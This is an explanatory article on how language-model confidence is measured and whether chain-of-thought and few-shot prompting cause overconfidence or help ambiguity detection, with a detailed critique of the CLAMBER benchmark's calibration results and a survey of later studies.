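# Do chain-of-thought and few-shot prompts make language models overconfident without helping them notice uncertainty?

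## How a language model's confidence is measured

A language model is a computer program that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It usually writes wrong answers in the same fluent tone as right ones, so people who rely on it also want an indication of how likely an answer is to be right. Researchers call this indication confidence, and they call a model overconfident when its average confidence exceeds its accuracy.

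Two kinds of prompt, the text a user gives a model, became standard because they often raise accuracy. Few-shot prompts show the model solved examples, and chain-of-thought prompts ask it to write out its reasoning before it answers. Researchers disagree about how these techniques affect confidence. Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *CLAMBER*, a benchmark of unclear queries, reported that both may make models overconfident while barely improving their ability to spot ambiguity. Testing that claim requires measuring overconfidence separately from the ability to spot ambiguity.

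### Examples, reasoning steps and reasoning models

Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) introduced GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters, in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. They tested it by placing solved examples, typically 10 to 100, in the prompt before the new question, and called this few-shot prompting. These examples do not change the model's parameters. A zero-shot prompt contains an instruction and no examples. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with many.

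Solved examples that show only the answer help less when a problem takes several steps. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) added the intermediate steps to each example, so that the model imitated the steps as well as the answer. With the largest models, this more than doubled accuracy on GSM8K, a benchmark of mathematical word problems. On the easiest single-step problems, accuracy rose only slightly or fell. Replacing the steps with a row of dots, or putting the reasoning after the answer, did not work much better than showing only the answer, which suggests that the benefit comes from steps written before the answer.

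Chain-of-thought prompting does not need examples. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) added only the words "Let's think step by step" and raised a GPT-3 variant's accuracy on GSM8K from 10.4% to 40.7%, though they found no gain on commonsense questions. Two studies of "chain-of-thought" may therefore be testing different prompts.

Developers train reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, to write long reasoning without being asked. According to Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, these models also differ from other models in that they explore alternatives, check their answers and backtrack. With some, users can set a reasoning budget, which limits how much reasoning text the model may write before answering.

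| Method | Sample prompt |
|---|---|
| Zero-shot | A library has 40 books on its shelves, lends out 12 and buys 5. How many are there now? |
| Few-shot | A shop has 10 hats and sells 3. How many remain? Answer: 7. A library has 40 books on its shelves, lends out 12 and buys 5. How many are there now? Answer: |
| Chain-of-thought with an example | A shop has 10 hats and sells 3. How many remain? The shop starts with 10 and loses 3, and 10 − 3 = 7. Answer: 7. A library has 40 books on its shelves, lends out 12 and buys 5. How many are there now? |
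| Chain-of-thought without examples | A library has 40 books on its shelves, lends out 12 and buys 5. How many are there now? Let's think step by step. |
| Reasoning model | The zero-shot prompt, unchanged. The model writes its reasoning unasked. |

### Doubting an answer and doubting a question

Suppose someone asks which football club was the first to win the European Cup, the Cup Winners' Cup and the UEFA Cup. The question has one answer, Juventus, and any doubt is about the answer. A model that lacks the fact should look it up or abstain, meaning decline to give a definite answer.

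Suppose someone asks a model which club was first to win "all three of those tournaments" without naming the tournaments. Knowing more about football would not help. The model should ask which tournaments the person means. To do that, it has to recognise that a question has several readings or lacks needed information, which is called ambiguity detection.

This pair of questions comes from *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), which uses 539 matched sets of questions to separate the two kinds of doubt. Each set has a question with a single right answer, a version with several acceptable answers, and a version that lacks a key detail. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 answered 94.8% of the single-answer questions correctly but never asked for clarification on the 539 questions with a missing detail. Of the five models tested, the one that asked most often did so 3.5% of the time. These low rates are partly due to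 the instructions, which required a short answer with no extra text. The results therefore don't show how often the models could ask for clarification if invited to query the question.

A question can also have several acceptable answers without needing clarification. In *The Illusion of Certainty*, Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025) give the example of asking which medication to take for type 2 diabetes, where several drugs are plausible, and contrast it with asking which hormone a person with type 1 diabetes lacks, where the answer is insulin. Epistemic uncertainty is a model's lack of knowledge, and aleatoric uncertainty is the spread of answers that the question itself allows. A system that ignores this distinction and treats all uncertainty as a sign of error will flag an ambiguous question as a probable mistake (*The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*,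 2026).

Researchers can also ask a model directly whether a question is ambiguous. The model's answer can be right or wrong, and the model can be more or less confident in it. Such an experiment separately measures how often these answers are right and how well the model's confidence in them matches their accuracy.

### Three confidence signals

*Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) groups the three main ways of measuring a model's confidence by source: what the model writes about its certainty, the probabilities it assigns to its tokens, and the consistency of its answers.

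Stated confidence is the certainty a model reports when asked. The simplest prompt in *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) asks for an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100. Yoon and colleagues had models choose among ten bands, from "Almost no chance" to "Almost certain". The request can come before or after the model answers. *Position* (2026) develops the first version, in which the model forecasts its own performance. *Why Don't You Know?* used the second, feeding each answer back to the model and asking for the probability that it was correct. Collecting stated confidence only requires sending the model messages, so it works on closed commercial systems. However, stated confidence is itself generated text and may not match the probabilities inside the model.

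Answer-token probability comes from those internal figures. At each step a model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the probability of a whole answer is the product over its tokens. Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, a study of models that take images as well as text, write it as

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{l=1}^{L} P(y_l \mid y_{<l},\, x)$$

where $x$ is the input, $y_1$ to $y_L$ are the tokens of the answer, and $y_{<l}$ stands for the answer tokens before the current one. An answer of two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.8 scores 0.72. Long answers score lower merely because they are long, so many studies use a per-token average instead. If the model has written out reasoning first, that reasoning becomes part of the text on which each probability depends, although its own tokens stay out of the product.

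This signal requires token probabilities. Researchers can get them from open-weight models, whose parameters anyone may download, and from some commercial services. Mei and colleagues note that they are generally not available from closed reasoning models. *Why Don't You Know?* therefore had to omit token-based methods when testing GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6, and outsiders cannot check how the signal behaves in those models.

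Agreement across samples needs no internal access, only patience and a larger bill. A researcher puts the same question to the model $K$ times, with some randomness in how it picks tokens, and counts the share of answers that match the most common one:

$$\text{Agreement} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbf{1}[a_k = A^*]$$

Here $a_k$ is the answer on attempt $k$, $A^*$ is the most common answer, and the bracketed term equals 1 when they match and 0 otherwise. Seven matching answers out of ten give a score of 0.7. The score is coarse when $K$ is small. For example, four attempts at a yes-or-no question can only give 0.5, 0.75 or 1. With free-form answers, a person or another program must also decide whether "Paris" and "The capital is Paris" count as the same answer.

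Agreement runs into trouble with questions that have several good answers. Asked to name one component of the fire triangle, a well-informed model might split its replies evenly among heat, fuel and oxygen. Its agreement would be about 0.33, although every reply was right. Tomov and colleagues show that this problem has no fix within the signal itself. They compare the model's distribution over answers, $p$, with the true distribution, $p^*$, and split the total uncertainty in two:

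$$\mathrm{CE}(p^*, p) = H(p^*) + \mathrm{KL}(p^* \,\|\, p)$$

The left side is the cross-entropy, which measures total uncertainty. The entropy $H(p^*)$ measures the spread of valid answers to the question, and the divergence $\mathrm{KL}$ measures the model's ignorance. If a model answers A half the time and B half the time, its ignorance is zero when both answers are equally valid, because the model matches the truth, and log 2 when only A is valid. The sampled answers have the same distribution in both cases, so no formula applied to them alone can distinguish the two.

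*Why Don't You Know?* found that when questions were missing details, models tended to settle on one reading and keep to it. Their answers were therefore consistent, which made the models look misleadingly certain.

Some studies combine the signals, so the labels in this literature need checking. Welch and colleagues ask the model whether an answer is correct, then divide the probability of "yes" by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". They call the result "self-reported confidence", although the model never reports it. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) defines "self-consistency" as the average stated confidence among the samples that share the majority answer, so a model could score 0.9 when only half of its samples agreed.

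### Scoring the confidence

Once every answer has a confidence, researchers can compare that confidence with whether the answer is right. Suppose a model answers $n$ questions. Let $c_i$ be its confidence in answer $i$, between 0 and 1, and let $o_i$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy: of the answers given 70% confidence, 70% should be right. The simplest check is the signed gap, mean confidence minus accuracy:

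$$\text{Gap} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} o_i$$

A positive gap means overconfidence and a negative one underconfidence. Because errors in opposite directions cancel out, a gap of zero can hide a good deal of miscalibration. Expected calibration error (ECE) avoids the cancelling. It sorts answers into $M$ groups, or bins, of similar confidence, takes the absolute difference between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin $B_m$, and averages these differences in proportion to bin size:

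$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

ECE uses the absolute difference between confidence and accuracy, so a rise in ECE alone does not prove overconfidence. A model with 70% confidence has an ECE of 0.30 whether it is overconfident, with 40% accuracy, or underconfident, with 100% accuracy.

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, with lower scores better:

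$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c_i - o_i)^2$$

Discrimination is the ability to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, short for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half:

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{n_R\, n_W}\sum_{i \in R}\sum_{j \in W}\Bigl(\mathbf{1}[c_i > c_j] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[c_i = c_j]\Bigr)$$

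$R$ and $W$ are the sets of right and wrong answers, and $n_R$ and $n_W$ are their sizes. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so halving every confidence leaves it unchanged but may make calibration much worse.

The choice of measure depends on the purpose. Yoon and colleagues report ECE, Brier score and AUROC together because ECE does not measure discrimination, AUROC does not measure calibration, and the Brier score reflects both. Welch and colleagues care mainly about when a system should abstain, so they favour measures of ranking and put ECE in a supplement.

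### Ten questions, six right answers

A small example makes the difference concrete. A model answers ten questions and gets six right. Its confidence could take many forms, among them these three:

| Confidence | Signed gap | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) 90% on every answer | +0.30 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| (b) 60% on every answer | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| (c) 95% on right answers, 85% on wrong ones | +0.31 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 1.0 |

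In case (a) all ten answers fall into one bin with 90% confidence and 60% accuracy, so the ECE is 0.30. The Brier score is (6 × 0.1² + 4 × 0.9²) / 10 = 0.33. In case (b) confidence and accuracy are both 60%, so the ECE is 0, and the Brier score is (6 × 0.4² + 4 × 0.6²) / 10 = 0.24. In both cases the right and wrong answers all have the same confidence, so the AUROC is 0.5.

The answers in case (c) fall into two bins if each bin is ten percentage points wide. The six right answers have 95% confidence and 100% accuracy, a difference of 0.05. The four wrong ones have 85% confidence and 0% accuracy, a difference of 0.85. Weighting each difference by its bin's share of the answers gives an ECE of 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.85 = 0.37. A wider bin that held all ten answers would give 0.31, so published ECE figures depend somewhat on the choice of bins. The Brier score is (6 × 0.05² + 4 × 0.85²) / 10,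 or about 0.29.

From (a) to (c), the model becomes slightly more overconfident and its calibration worsens, but a user who accepted only answers with confidence above 90% would now keep all six right answers and reject all four wrong ones. From (a) to (b), the overconfidence disappears, but the user still cannot tell which four answers to distrust. Calibration and discrimination can therefore move in opposite directions, so the claims that a model is "more overconfident" and "no better at detecting uncertainty" need separate evidence.

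Case (c) is also easier to repair than case (a). If someone checks a batch of answers and finds that right ones get 95% and wrong ones get 85%, they can relabel the scores to make case (c) both calibrated and useful. Relabelling case (a) can only turn it into case (b). Yet the Brier score ranks (b) ahead of (c) before relabelling, because the penalty for 85% confidence in wrong answers outweighs the credit for separating right answers from wrong ones.

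Prompts are harder to compare when they change accuracy, because higher accuracy can improve the signed gap and the Brier score by itself. Suppose worked examples raise the number of right answers in case (a) from six to eight, while the model still gives every answer 90% confidence. The signed gap falls from 0.30 to 0.10 and the Brier score from 0.33 to 0.17, but the AUROC stays at 0.5 because the model's confidence still doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

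Real models come close to these patterns. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that small instruction-tuned models, with 3 to 9 billion parameters, state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time whether they are right or wrong, much as in case (a). Yoon and colleagues found something like case (c) on multiple-choice tests. Some models without extended reasoning stated 95% confidence when the answer they had worked out was among the options, and 85% when it was missing and they had to pick the closest one. This raised their AUROC, but the cue came from the multiple-choice format, so the advantage might vanish on open-ended questions.

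A confidence measure that separates right from wrong answers well on clear questions may do worse when some questions are unclear. On the single-answer questions in *Why Don't You Know?*, GPT-4.1's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.921, compared with 0.722 for its answer-token probability. When the researchers added questions with missing details and counted any definite answer to them as wrong, the AUROC of stated confidence fell to 0.662, while that of answer-token probability was nearly unchanged at 0.729. For Qwen-2.5-14b, a smaller open-weight model, stated confidence fell only from 0.793 to 0.773 and was the best of the 16 methods tested on the mixed set.

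## The claim that prompting adds confidence but not ambiguity detection

CLAMBER tests only whether a model can recognize that a query needs clarification before answering it. Zhang and colleagues ran the benchmark on models from 2022 and 2023, so its scores are out of date. Their conclusion about prompting extends beyond those models, but it rests on a rough measure of confidence and on prompts that changed more than one thing at once.

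### Eight kinds of unclear query

The full benchmark has 12,134 queries, including 5,782 ambiguous ones that each come with a clarifying question. Zhang and colleagues sort the ambiguity into eight kinds, according to whether it comes from the model's knowledge, the wording of the query or a detail the user left out.

| Source of trouble | Kind | Example | What is unclear | Ambiguous queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
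| Knowledge | Unfamiliar | Find the price of Samsung Chromecast. | Whether the user means Google Chromecast or Samsung Chromebook | 684 |
| Knowledge | Contradiction | A sorting task whose examples fit two rules | Which rule to apply | 600 |
| Wording | Lexical | Tell me about the source of Nile. | The river or a board game | 815 |
| Wording | Semantic | When did he land on the moon? | Who "he" is | 400 |
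| Missing detail | Whom | Suggest me some gifts for my mother. | What the mother likes | 762 |
| Missing detail | When | How many goals did Argentina score in the World Cup? | Which year's tournament | 779 |
| Missing detail | Where | Tell me how to reach New York. | Where the journey starts | 487 |
| Missing detail | What | Who played Thanos in Guardians of the Galaxy? | The television series, the film or the game | 1,255 |

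In a contradiction query, the model has to infer a hidden category from examples. "The critic is in the restaurant" is labeled X and "The butterfly is in the river" is labeled Y, so X might stand for a human or for an indoor place. The model must then label a sentence about a boar in a theatre, which gets a different label under each rule.

The queries come from existing datasets. GPT-4 wrote or labelled some of the material, and five language experts checked it. Two of the paper's authors re-examined 400 queries and found 92.4% of the labels correct.

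Some labels are debatable for a different reason. Many "unfamiliar" queries ask about invented species, for example "What is the latitude of the habitat of inyidiidae?" That question has only one reading, and a model could reasonably reply that it doesn't know the animal. Labelling it ambiguous confuses uncertainty about the answer with uncertainty about what the question means. In one of the semantic queries, Matthew bought Joshua a pizza "after he asked for more food", and the model has to say who asked. The benchmark labels this ambiguous, though many readers would settle on Joshua.

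### Four prompts and a forced choice

The five models were ChatGPT (GPT-3.5-Turbo), Vicuna-13B, Llama2-70B, Llama2-13B and a version of Llama2-13B that other developers had tuned to follow instructions, here called Llama2-13B-I. Zhang and colleagues call all of them except ChatGPT "small-scale", including Llama2-70B.

The basic prompt tells the model either to answer or to ask a clarifying question, and to open its reply with a set phrase that shows which it has chosen. The chain-of-thought prompt tells the model to decide first whether the question is ambiguous, write out its analysis, and then answer or ask. The few-shot prompt adds two solved examples, one clear and one ambiguous, to the basic prompt. In the published version, the clear example is a question about who played Michael Myers in Rob Zombie's film, and the ambiguous one is a request for Mother's Day gift ideas, with a sample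 reply asking about the mother's interests. The fourth prompt adds a written analysis to each example. The researchers tried three wordings and reported averages.

The test sample has 200 ambiguous queries of each kind and, in total, as many clear queries as ambiguous ones. Zhang and colleagues give its size as 3,600, but their category counts add up to 3,200. Because half the queries are ambiguous, a model can score 50% by guessing at random or by calling every query ambiguous.

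### The case against the two techniques

No model did much better than that. ChatGPT had the highest average accuracy across the four prompts, at 54.25%. Its best single result was 57.38%, with chain-of-thought. The two examples lowered its accuracy from 54.34% to 51.66%.

Zhang and colleagues then gave ChatGPT more examples, balanced between ambiguous and clear and drawn from various categories. Few-shot prompting beat the basic prompt only once there were about 12. They suggest that with just a few examples, the model picks up superficial patterns that conflict with its existing knowledge, and note that 12 examples can exceed the input limit of most of the smaller models. The experiments that introduced few-shot prompting typically used 10 to 100 examples, so CLAMBER's main test, which used two, tested a weak form of the technique.

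In CLAMBER, Zhang and colleagues measured confidence by agreement across four answers to each query. The most striking result came from Llama2-13B, whose ECE rose from 28.48% under the basic prompt to 45.14% with chain-of-thought and 44.10% with examples. Its AUROC fell from 57.00% to 48.22% and 50.55%, respectively. From results like these, they concluded that both techniques "may lead to the overconfidence issue in small-scale LLMs" and make ambiguity detection less accurate.

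The same techniques did help ChatGPT with CLAMBER's other task, writing the clarifying question. Human judges found 46.45% of its questions helpful under the basic prompt, 50.47% with chain-of-thought, 51.58% with examples and 53.29% with both. For Llama2-13B-I, the share fell from 33.07% to 14.16% when examples were added to the prompt.

### How far one model carries the result

The full set of calibration scores gives a more mixed picture than Llama2-13B alone. Lower ECE and higher AUROC are better.

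| Model | ECE, basic prompt | ECE, chain-of-thought | ECE, two examples | AUROC, basic prompt | AUROC, chain-of-thought | AUROC, two examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 21.47 | 19.81 | 25.66 | 49.73 | 51.37 | 48.70 |
| Llama2-13B-I | 22.43 | 19.91 | 20.99 | 56.18 | 56.40 | 56.56 |
| Llama2-13B | 28.48 | 45.14 | 44.10 | 57.00 | 48.22 | 50.55 |
| Llama2-70B | 48.21 | 47.24 | 31.68 | 50.74 | 56.33 | 43.84 |
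| ChatGPT | 29.74 | 16.30 | 13.40 | 54.35 | 57.35 | 51.57 |

With chain-of-thought, ECE worsened only in Llama2-13B and AUROC improved in the other four models, so the results do not support a general claim that chain-of-thought adds overconfidence. Detection accuracy rose in three models and fell in two, one of them by less than a tenth of a point. Even ChatGPT, the most accurate model with chain-of-thought, gained only three points, which supports the claim that chain-of-thought barely improves detection.

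Examples had a different effect. ECE improved in three models, by more than 16 points in Llama2-70B and ChatGPT, but AUROC and detection accuracy each fell in four. Across the five models, ECE improved by 2.9 points on average and AUROC fell by 3.4. Examples therefore tended to bring confidence closer to accuracy overall but make it less useful for identifying wrong verdicts. The abstract's statement that both techniques "may result in overconfidence" does not convey this difference.

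Several of the changes are too small to interpret. With 3,200 queries, an accuracy or AUROC near 50% has a standard error of about one point, and the tables have no error bars. Llama2-13B-I's AUROC gains of 0.22 and 0.38 points could easily be due to chance. The four ECE changes of 15 points or more are not due to chance, but two of them are improvements.

### What a high ECE means when accuracy is near 50%

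ECE has no sign, so Llama2-13B's rise to 45.14 could in principle reflect underconfidence. The design of the test makes that unlikely. Let $O$ be the part of the ECE that comes from groups of answers with too much confidence and $U$ the part from groups with too little. Then

$$\text{ECE} = O + U, \qquad \text{mean confidence} - \text{accuracy} = O - U$$

Agreement with the majority on a two-way choice cannot fall below 0.5. If accuracy is about 0.5, $O - U$ cannot be negative, so overconfidence must make up at least half of the ECE.

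Llama2-13B's AUROC of 48.22 with chain-of-thought means that its right and wrong verdicts had much the same confidence. Its accuracy was therefore probably close to 51% at every level of agreement. If so, it was overconfident at every level above 0.5, and nearly all of its ECE is overconfidence. Adding the ECE of 45 points to its accuracy of 51% then gives an estimated average confidence of about 96%.

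The same sum gives about 84% under the basic prompt and 91% with examples. Chain-of-thought did make Llama2-13B's verdicts more uniform, which accounts for about 12 of the 17 points its ECE rose. Lower accuracy accounts for the rest. With examples, its ECE rose 16 points, and about 9 of those came from lower accuracy rather than greater confidence. For ChatGPT, the estimate falls from 84% to 74% with chain-of-thought and 65% with examples, the opposite of the claim that prompting adds confidence.

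A moderate ECE in this test means much less than it seems to. Suppose a model tossed a coin for every verdict. Of the 16 equally likely results of four tosses, 2 are unanimous, 8 split three to one and 6 split evenly. Accuracy would be 50% in each group, so

$$\text{ECE} = \tfrac{2}{16}\,|0.5 - 1| + \tfrac{8}{16}\,|0.5 - 0.75| + \tfrac{6}{16}\,|0.5 - 0.5| = 0.1875$$

The coin-tossing model would look overconfident, with an ECE of 18.75, although no model could be less consistent in its answers. The ECE is this high because there are few answers per query; with hundreds, it would shrink towards zero. Vicuna-13B and Llama2-13B-I score between 19.81 and 25.66 under all three prompts, not far above this level. At the other extreme, a model that called every query ambiguous would give the same answer every time, be right half the time and have an ECE of 50.

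Llama2-13B moved towards always asking for clarification. Each of the four missing-detail categories has 200 ambiguous queries, and all four share the same 800 clear ones, so a model that always asks scores 20% in each category. Llama2-13B scored between 42% and 46% on these categories under the basic prompt, but only 24% to 25% with either chain-of-thought or examples. Llama2-70B already scored about 21% under the basic prompt. Zhang and colleagues also note that the small models tended to classify most queries as ambiguous.

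This changes what "overconfidence" means in CLAMBER. Llama2-13B became too consistent in asking for clarification, even when the question was clear, whereas the word suggests a model that answers unclear questions too confidently. A user would find the needless requests tiresome, but they're a different fault from confidently giving a wrong answer.

The same imbalance affects the praise for ChatGPT. Zhang and colleagues describe its performance on missing details as excellent, based on accuracies between 63% and 69% when the prompt includes examples. A model that never asked for clarification would score 80% on those categories. The category scores also need some caution because they seem likely to contain a copying error. ChatGPT has the same accuracy in seven of the eight categories whether or not the examples include reasoning, but its overall accuracy differs by almost two points.

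Zhang and colleagues also do not fully describe how they sampled answers. They state that they ran ChatGPT at temperature 0, where a model picks its most likely token each time. Four such answers would almost always match, which would put ChatGPT's ECE under the basic prompt near 46. The reported figure is 29.74, so they must have drawn the answers for the confidence test in some other way. They also do not specify whether they counted agreement with the majority or with a first answer. The floor on average confidence holds under either rule. If a model calls a query ambiguous with probability $p$, two independent verdicts match with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$, which is never below 0.5.

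The researchers never asked a model how sure it was, so CLAMBER offers no direct evidence on whether either technique changes the confidence a model reports. They also didn't measure how confident a model was in its answer to a clear question, because they scored its judgment of whether the question was ambiguous, not the answer itself.

### Reasoning mixed with an instruction to look for ambiguity

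The basic prompt only offers the model a choice between answering and asking. The chain-of-thought prompt adds a request for reasoning and an instruction to check whether the question is ambiguous. Any difference in results between the two prompts could come from either addition.

The distinction matters because a model may judge a question to be ambiguous and answer it anyway. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026), a test of ten models from the OpenAI, Claude and Qwen families, found that they recognise ambiguity but rarely ask clarifying questions. Under CLAMBER's basic prompt, a model is scored on whether it asks for clarification, while the chain-of-thought prompt tells it to judge first whether the question is ambiguous and then act on that judgement. ChatGPT's accuracy on words with several meanings rose from 53.50% to 74.00% under the chain-of-thought prompt, but the instruction to judge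 first could have produced that gain without the reasoning. Testing a third prompt that asked for the judgement alone would have shown whether it did.

CLAMBER does contain a somewhat cleaner comparison, between the two few-shot prompts. They share the same instruction and the same examples, and only one of them shows written analysis. Adding the analysis raised accuracy in four models of five:

| Model | Accuracy, examples only | Accuracy, examples with reasoning |
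|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 50.25 | 53.50 |
| Llama2-13B-I | 47.13 | 45.97 |
| Llama2-13B | 46.56 | 52.19 |
| Llama2-70B | 46.66 | 54.93 |
| ChatGPT | 51.66 | 53.60 |

The analysis in the examples is itself about ambiguity, so this comparison does not fully isolate the effect of reasoning either. Still, it counts against the view that reasoning harms detection. Llama2-13B, the source of most of the evidence for overconfidence, gained more than five points. The calibration tables omit the combined prompt, so they do not show whether confidence rose as well.

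The reply limit may have put chain-of-thought at a disadvantage. The researchers capped every reply at 128 new tokens, roughly a short paragraph, and the chain-of-thought prompt requires the analysis to come before the verdict, so a long analysis could be cut off before the verdict appeared. The paper doesn't report how many replies were unfinished. Some scores suggest that there were replies that fitted neither permitted form. For example, Llama2-13B got only 14.75% of contradiction queries right with examples, on a balanced set where always choosing the same option would score 50%.

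Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their results probably depend on the wording of the prompts and that they tested only five models. These limits weaken the claim about confidence more than the finding of low accuracy, because accuracy was low in every model but ECE rose in only some.

### Newer models on the same problem

Later models do slightly better on CLAMBER's queries. *CLAIM* (Yang, Zhao and Dou, August 2026) tested seven open-weight models on them without including examples in the prompt. Llama-3.1-8B scored 54.87%, and Qwen3-14B scored highest at 62.25%. The larger Qwen3-32B scored 57.80%, so larger models did not always score higher. Yang and colleagues also trained Llama-3.1-8B to decide when to ask a clarifying question, which raised its score to 65.18%.

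Two of the seven models are reasoning models, and they had no advantage in accuracy. DeepSeek-R1 scored 58.16% and QwQ-32B 57.94%, compared with 58.96% for DeepSeek-V3, which answers without extended reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 asked for clarification more often than DeepSeek-V3 but was hardly better at telling which queries were ambiguous. It flagged about 71% of the ambiguous queries and 55% of the clear ones, compared with about 50% and 32% for DeepSeek-V3. These rates can be calculated from each model's accuracy and F1 score because half the queries are ambiguous. F1 combines the share of ambiguous queries a model catches with the share of its flags that are correct.

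*Correct-Detect* (2025) found a similar trade-off in OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, on the dataset of unclear pronouns from which CLAMBER draws its semantic category. Under two prompts, o3 detected 73% and 84% of the ambiguous cases but answered only 42% and 36% of the clear ones correctly. Chain-of-thought prompting had the same effect on a model without built-in reasoning. A test with only ambiguous questions would have shown the better detection but missed the errors on clear cases.

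*CLAMBER* found that Llama2-13B's answers became more one-sided when it reasoned, but *Evaluating Chinese Ambiguity Understanding in Large Language Models* (2026) found the reverse in newer models. Without reasoning, many of them gave the same answer, such as "Yes", whatever the sentence. Chain-of-thought prompts helped, as did Qwen3's optional thinking mode. Detecting ambiguity remained difficult even with reasoning, and neither larger models nor newer versions were reliably better at it.

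None of these runs repeats CLAMBER's confidence measurements. Yang and colleagues report neither ECE nor AUROC, so the claim that prompting makes models overconfident about ambiguity still rests on the original five models. The models Yang and colleagues tested are also well behind the strongest systems of late 2026.

Newer evidence suggests that a model's confidence is a poor guide to ambiguity when it isn't asked to reason. In *Detect Before You Disambiguate*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked three open-weight models in a single prompt whether a question was ambiguous and used the probability of "yes" as a score. They measured how well this score separated ambiguous from clear questions using AUROC, where guessing would give 0.5. On 500 questions from AmbigQA, another of CLAMBER's sources, the AUROC was between 0.501 and 0.545. Sampling several answers and measuring their disagreement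 did about as badly, at 0.491 to 0.558, which is consistent with Tomov and colleagues' argument about sampled answers.

The models may score poorly even though they have the information needed to detect ambiguity. In *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs*, Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025) trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, recorded as the models read a question and before they began to answer. The classifiers separated ambiguous AmbigQA questions from clarified versions with 91% to 95% accuracy, though they might partly have been detecting the more specific wording of the clarified versions. Changing the activity of just three neurons in Llama 3.1 8B also made it decline to answer or ask for clarification on 52% of the ambiguous questions it had previously answered outright. This suggests that at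 least some of the signal was in the model and could affect its replies, but had not done so in normal use.

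## The case that reasoning inflates confidence, even in wrong answers

CLAMBER measured confidence by how often a model's sampled answers agreed, and chain-of-thought clearly raised it in only one of five models. Stronger evidence comes from studies of answer-token probability, the probability a model assigns to its final answer as it writes it. These studies score answers known to be right or wrong, so they test for overconfidence but not ambiguity detection.

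### Seven models on the same exam

Fu, Conde and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Choice Questions*, gave seven models more than 15,000 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 subjects. One prompt told the model to reply with only the letter of its answer, and the other told it to think in at least three steps first. Both included the same solved problem about a car's average speed, but only the second showed the working, so the prompts differed in reasoning and not in the number of examples. The researchers then compared the probability each model gave to its chosen letter under the two prompts.

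All seven models were more confident on average when they reasoned. Accuracy rose too, so some of the extra confidence could have been deserved. The calibration errors show how much was not:

| Model | ECE, direct | ECE, with reasoning | Same answer both times: direct | Same answer both times: with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.11 | 0.28 | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 0.11 | 0.29 | 0.06 | 0.21 |
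| Mistral 7B | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.09 |

ECE rose in the five smaller open-weight models and fell in the two OpenAI models. The last two columns cover only the questions on which a model chose the same letter under both prompts. Its accuracy on these questions is the same under both prompts, so any change in ECE comes from confidence alone. On these questions, ECE rose in all seven models.

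Reasoning added a little unwarranted confidence to the answers GPT-4o left unchanged, but it corrected enough other answers to improve calibration overall. Someone relying on GPT-4o would care more about the overall figure. Across all questions, Brier scores worsened in four models and improved in Gemma, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o.

Confidence rose in nearly every subject, with the largest increases mostly in the sciences. In subjects that need little reasoning, such as history and moral disputes, accuracy barely changed and often fell, yet the models became much more confident in their wrong answers.

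### Why wrong answers gain more

Fu and colleagues also found that confidence rose more for wrong answers than for right ones. Part of this may be a ceiling effect, because the models were already more confident in their right answers and a probability cannot exceed 1. Suppose a model answering directly assigns a probability of 90% to its right answers and 60% to its wrong ones, and reasoning multiplies the odds by five in both cases. For the right answers, odds of 9 to 1 become 45 to 1, or about 98%. For the wrong answers, odds of 1.5 to 1 become 7.5 to 1, or about 88%. The wrong answers therefore gain about 28 points and the right ones only about 8.

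Reasoning also changes which answers are wrong. If it corrects low-confidence mistakes and leaves high-confidence ones, average confidence in wrong answers rises even if no individual probability changes. This can't be the whole explanation, because ECE also rose on the questions where the answer stayed the same.

Even with a ceiling effect, the inflated figures can still do harm. In the example, a user who accepts any answer above 85% confidence would reject the wrong answers without reasoning but accept them with it. Raising the threshold to 95% would separate right answers from wrong ones again, but only if the right answers still rank higher in confidence after reasoning.

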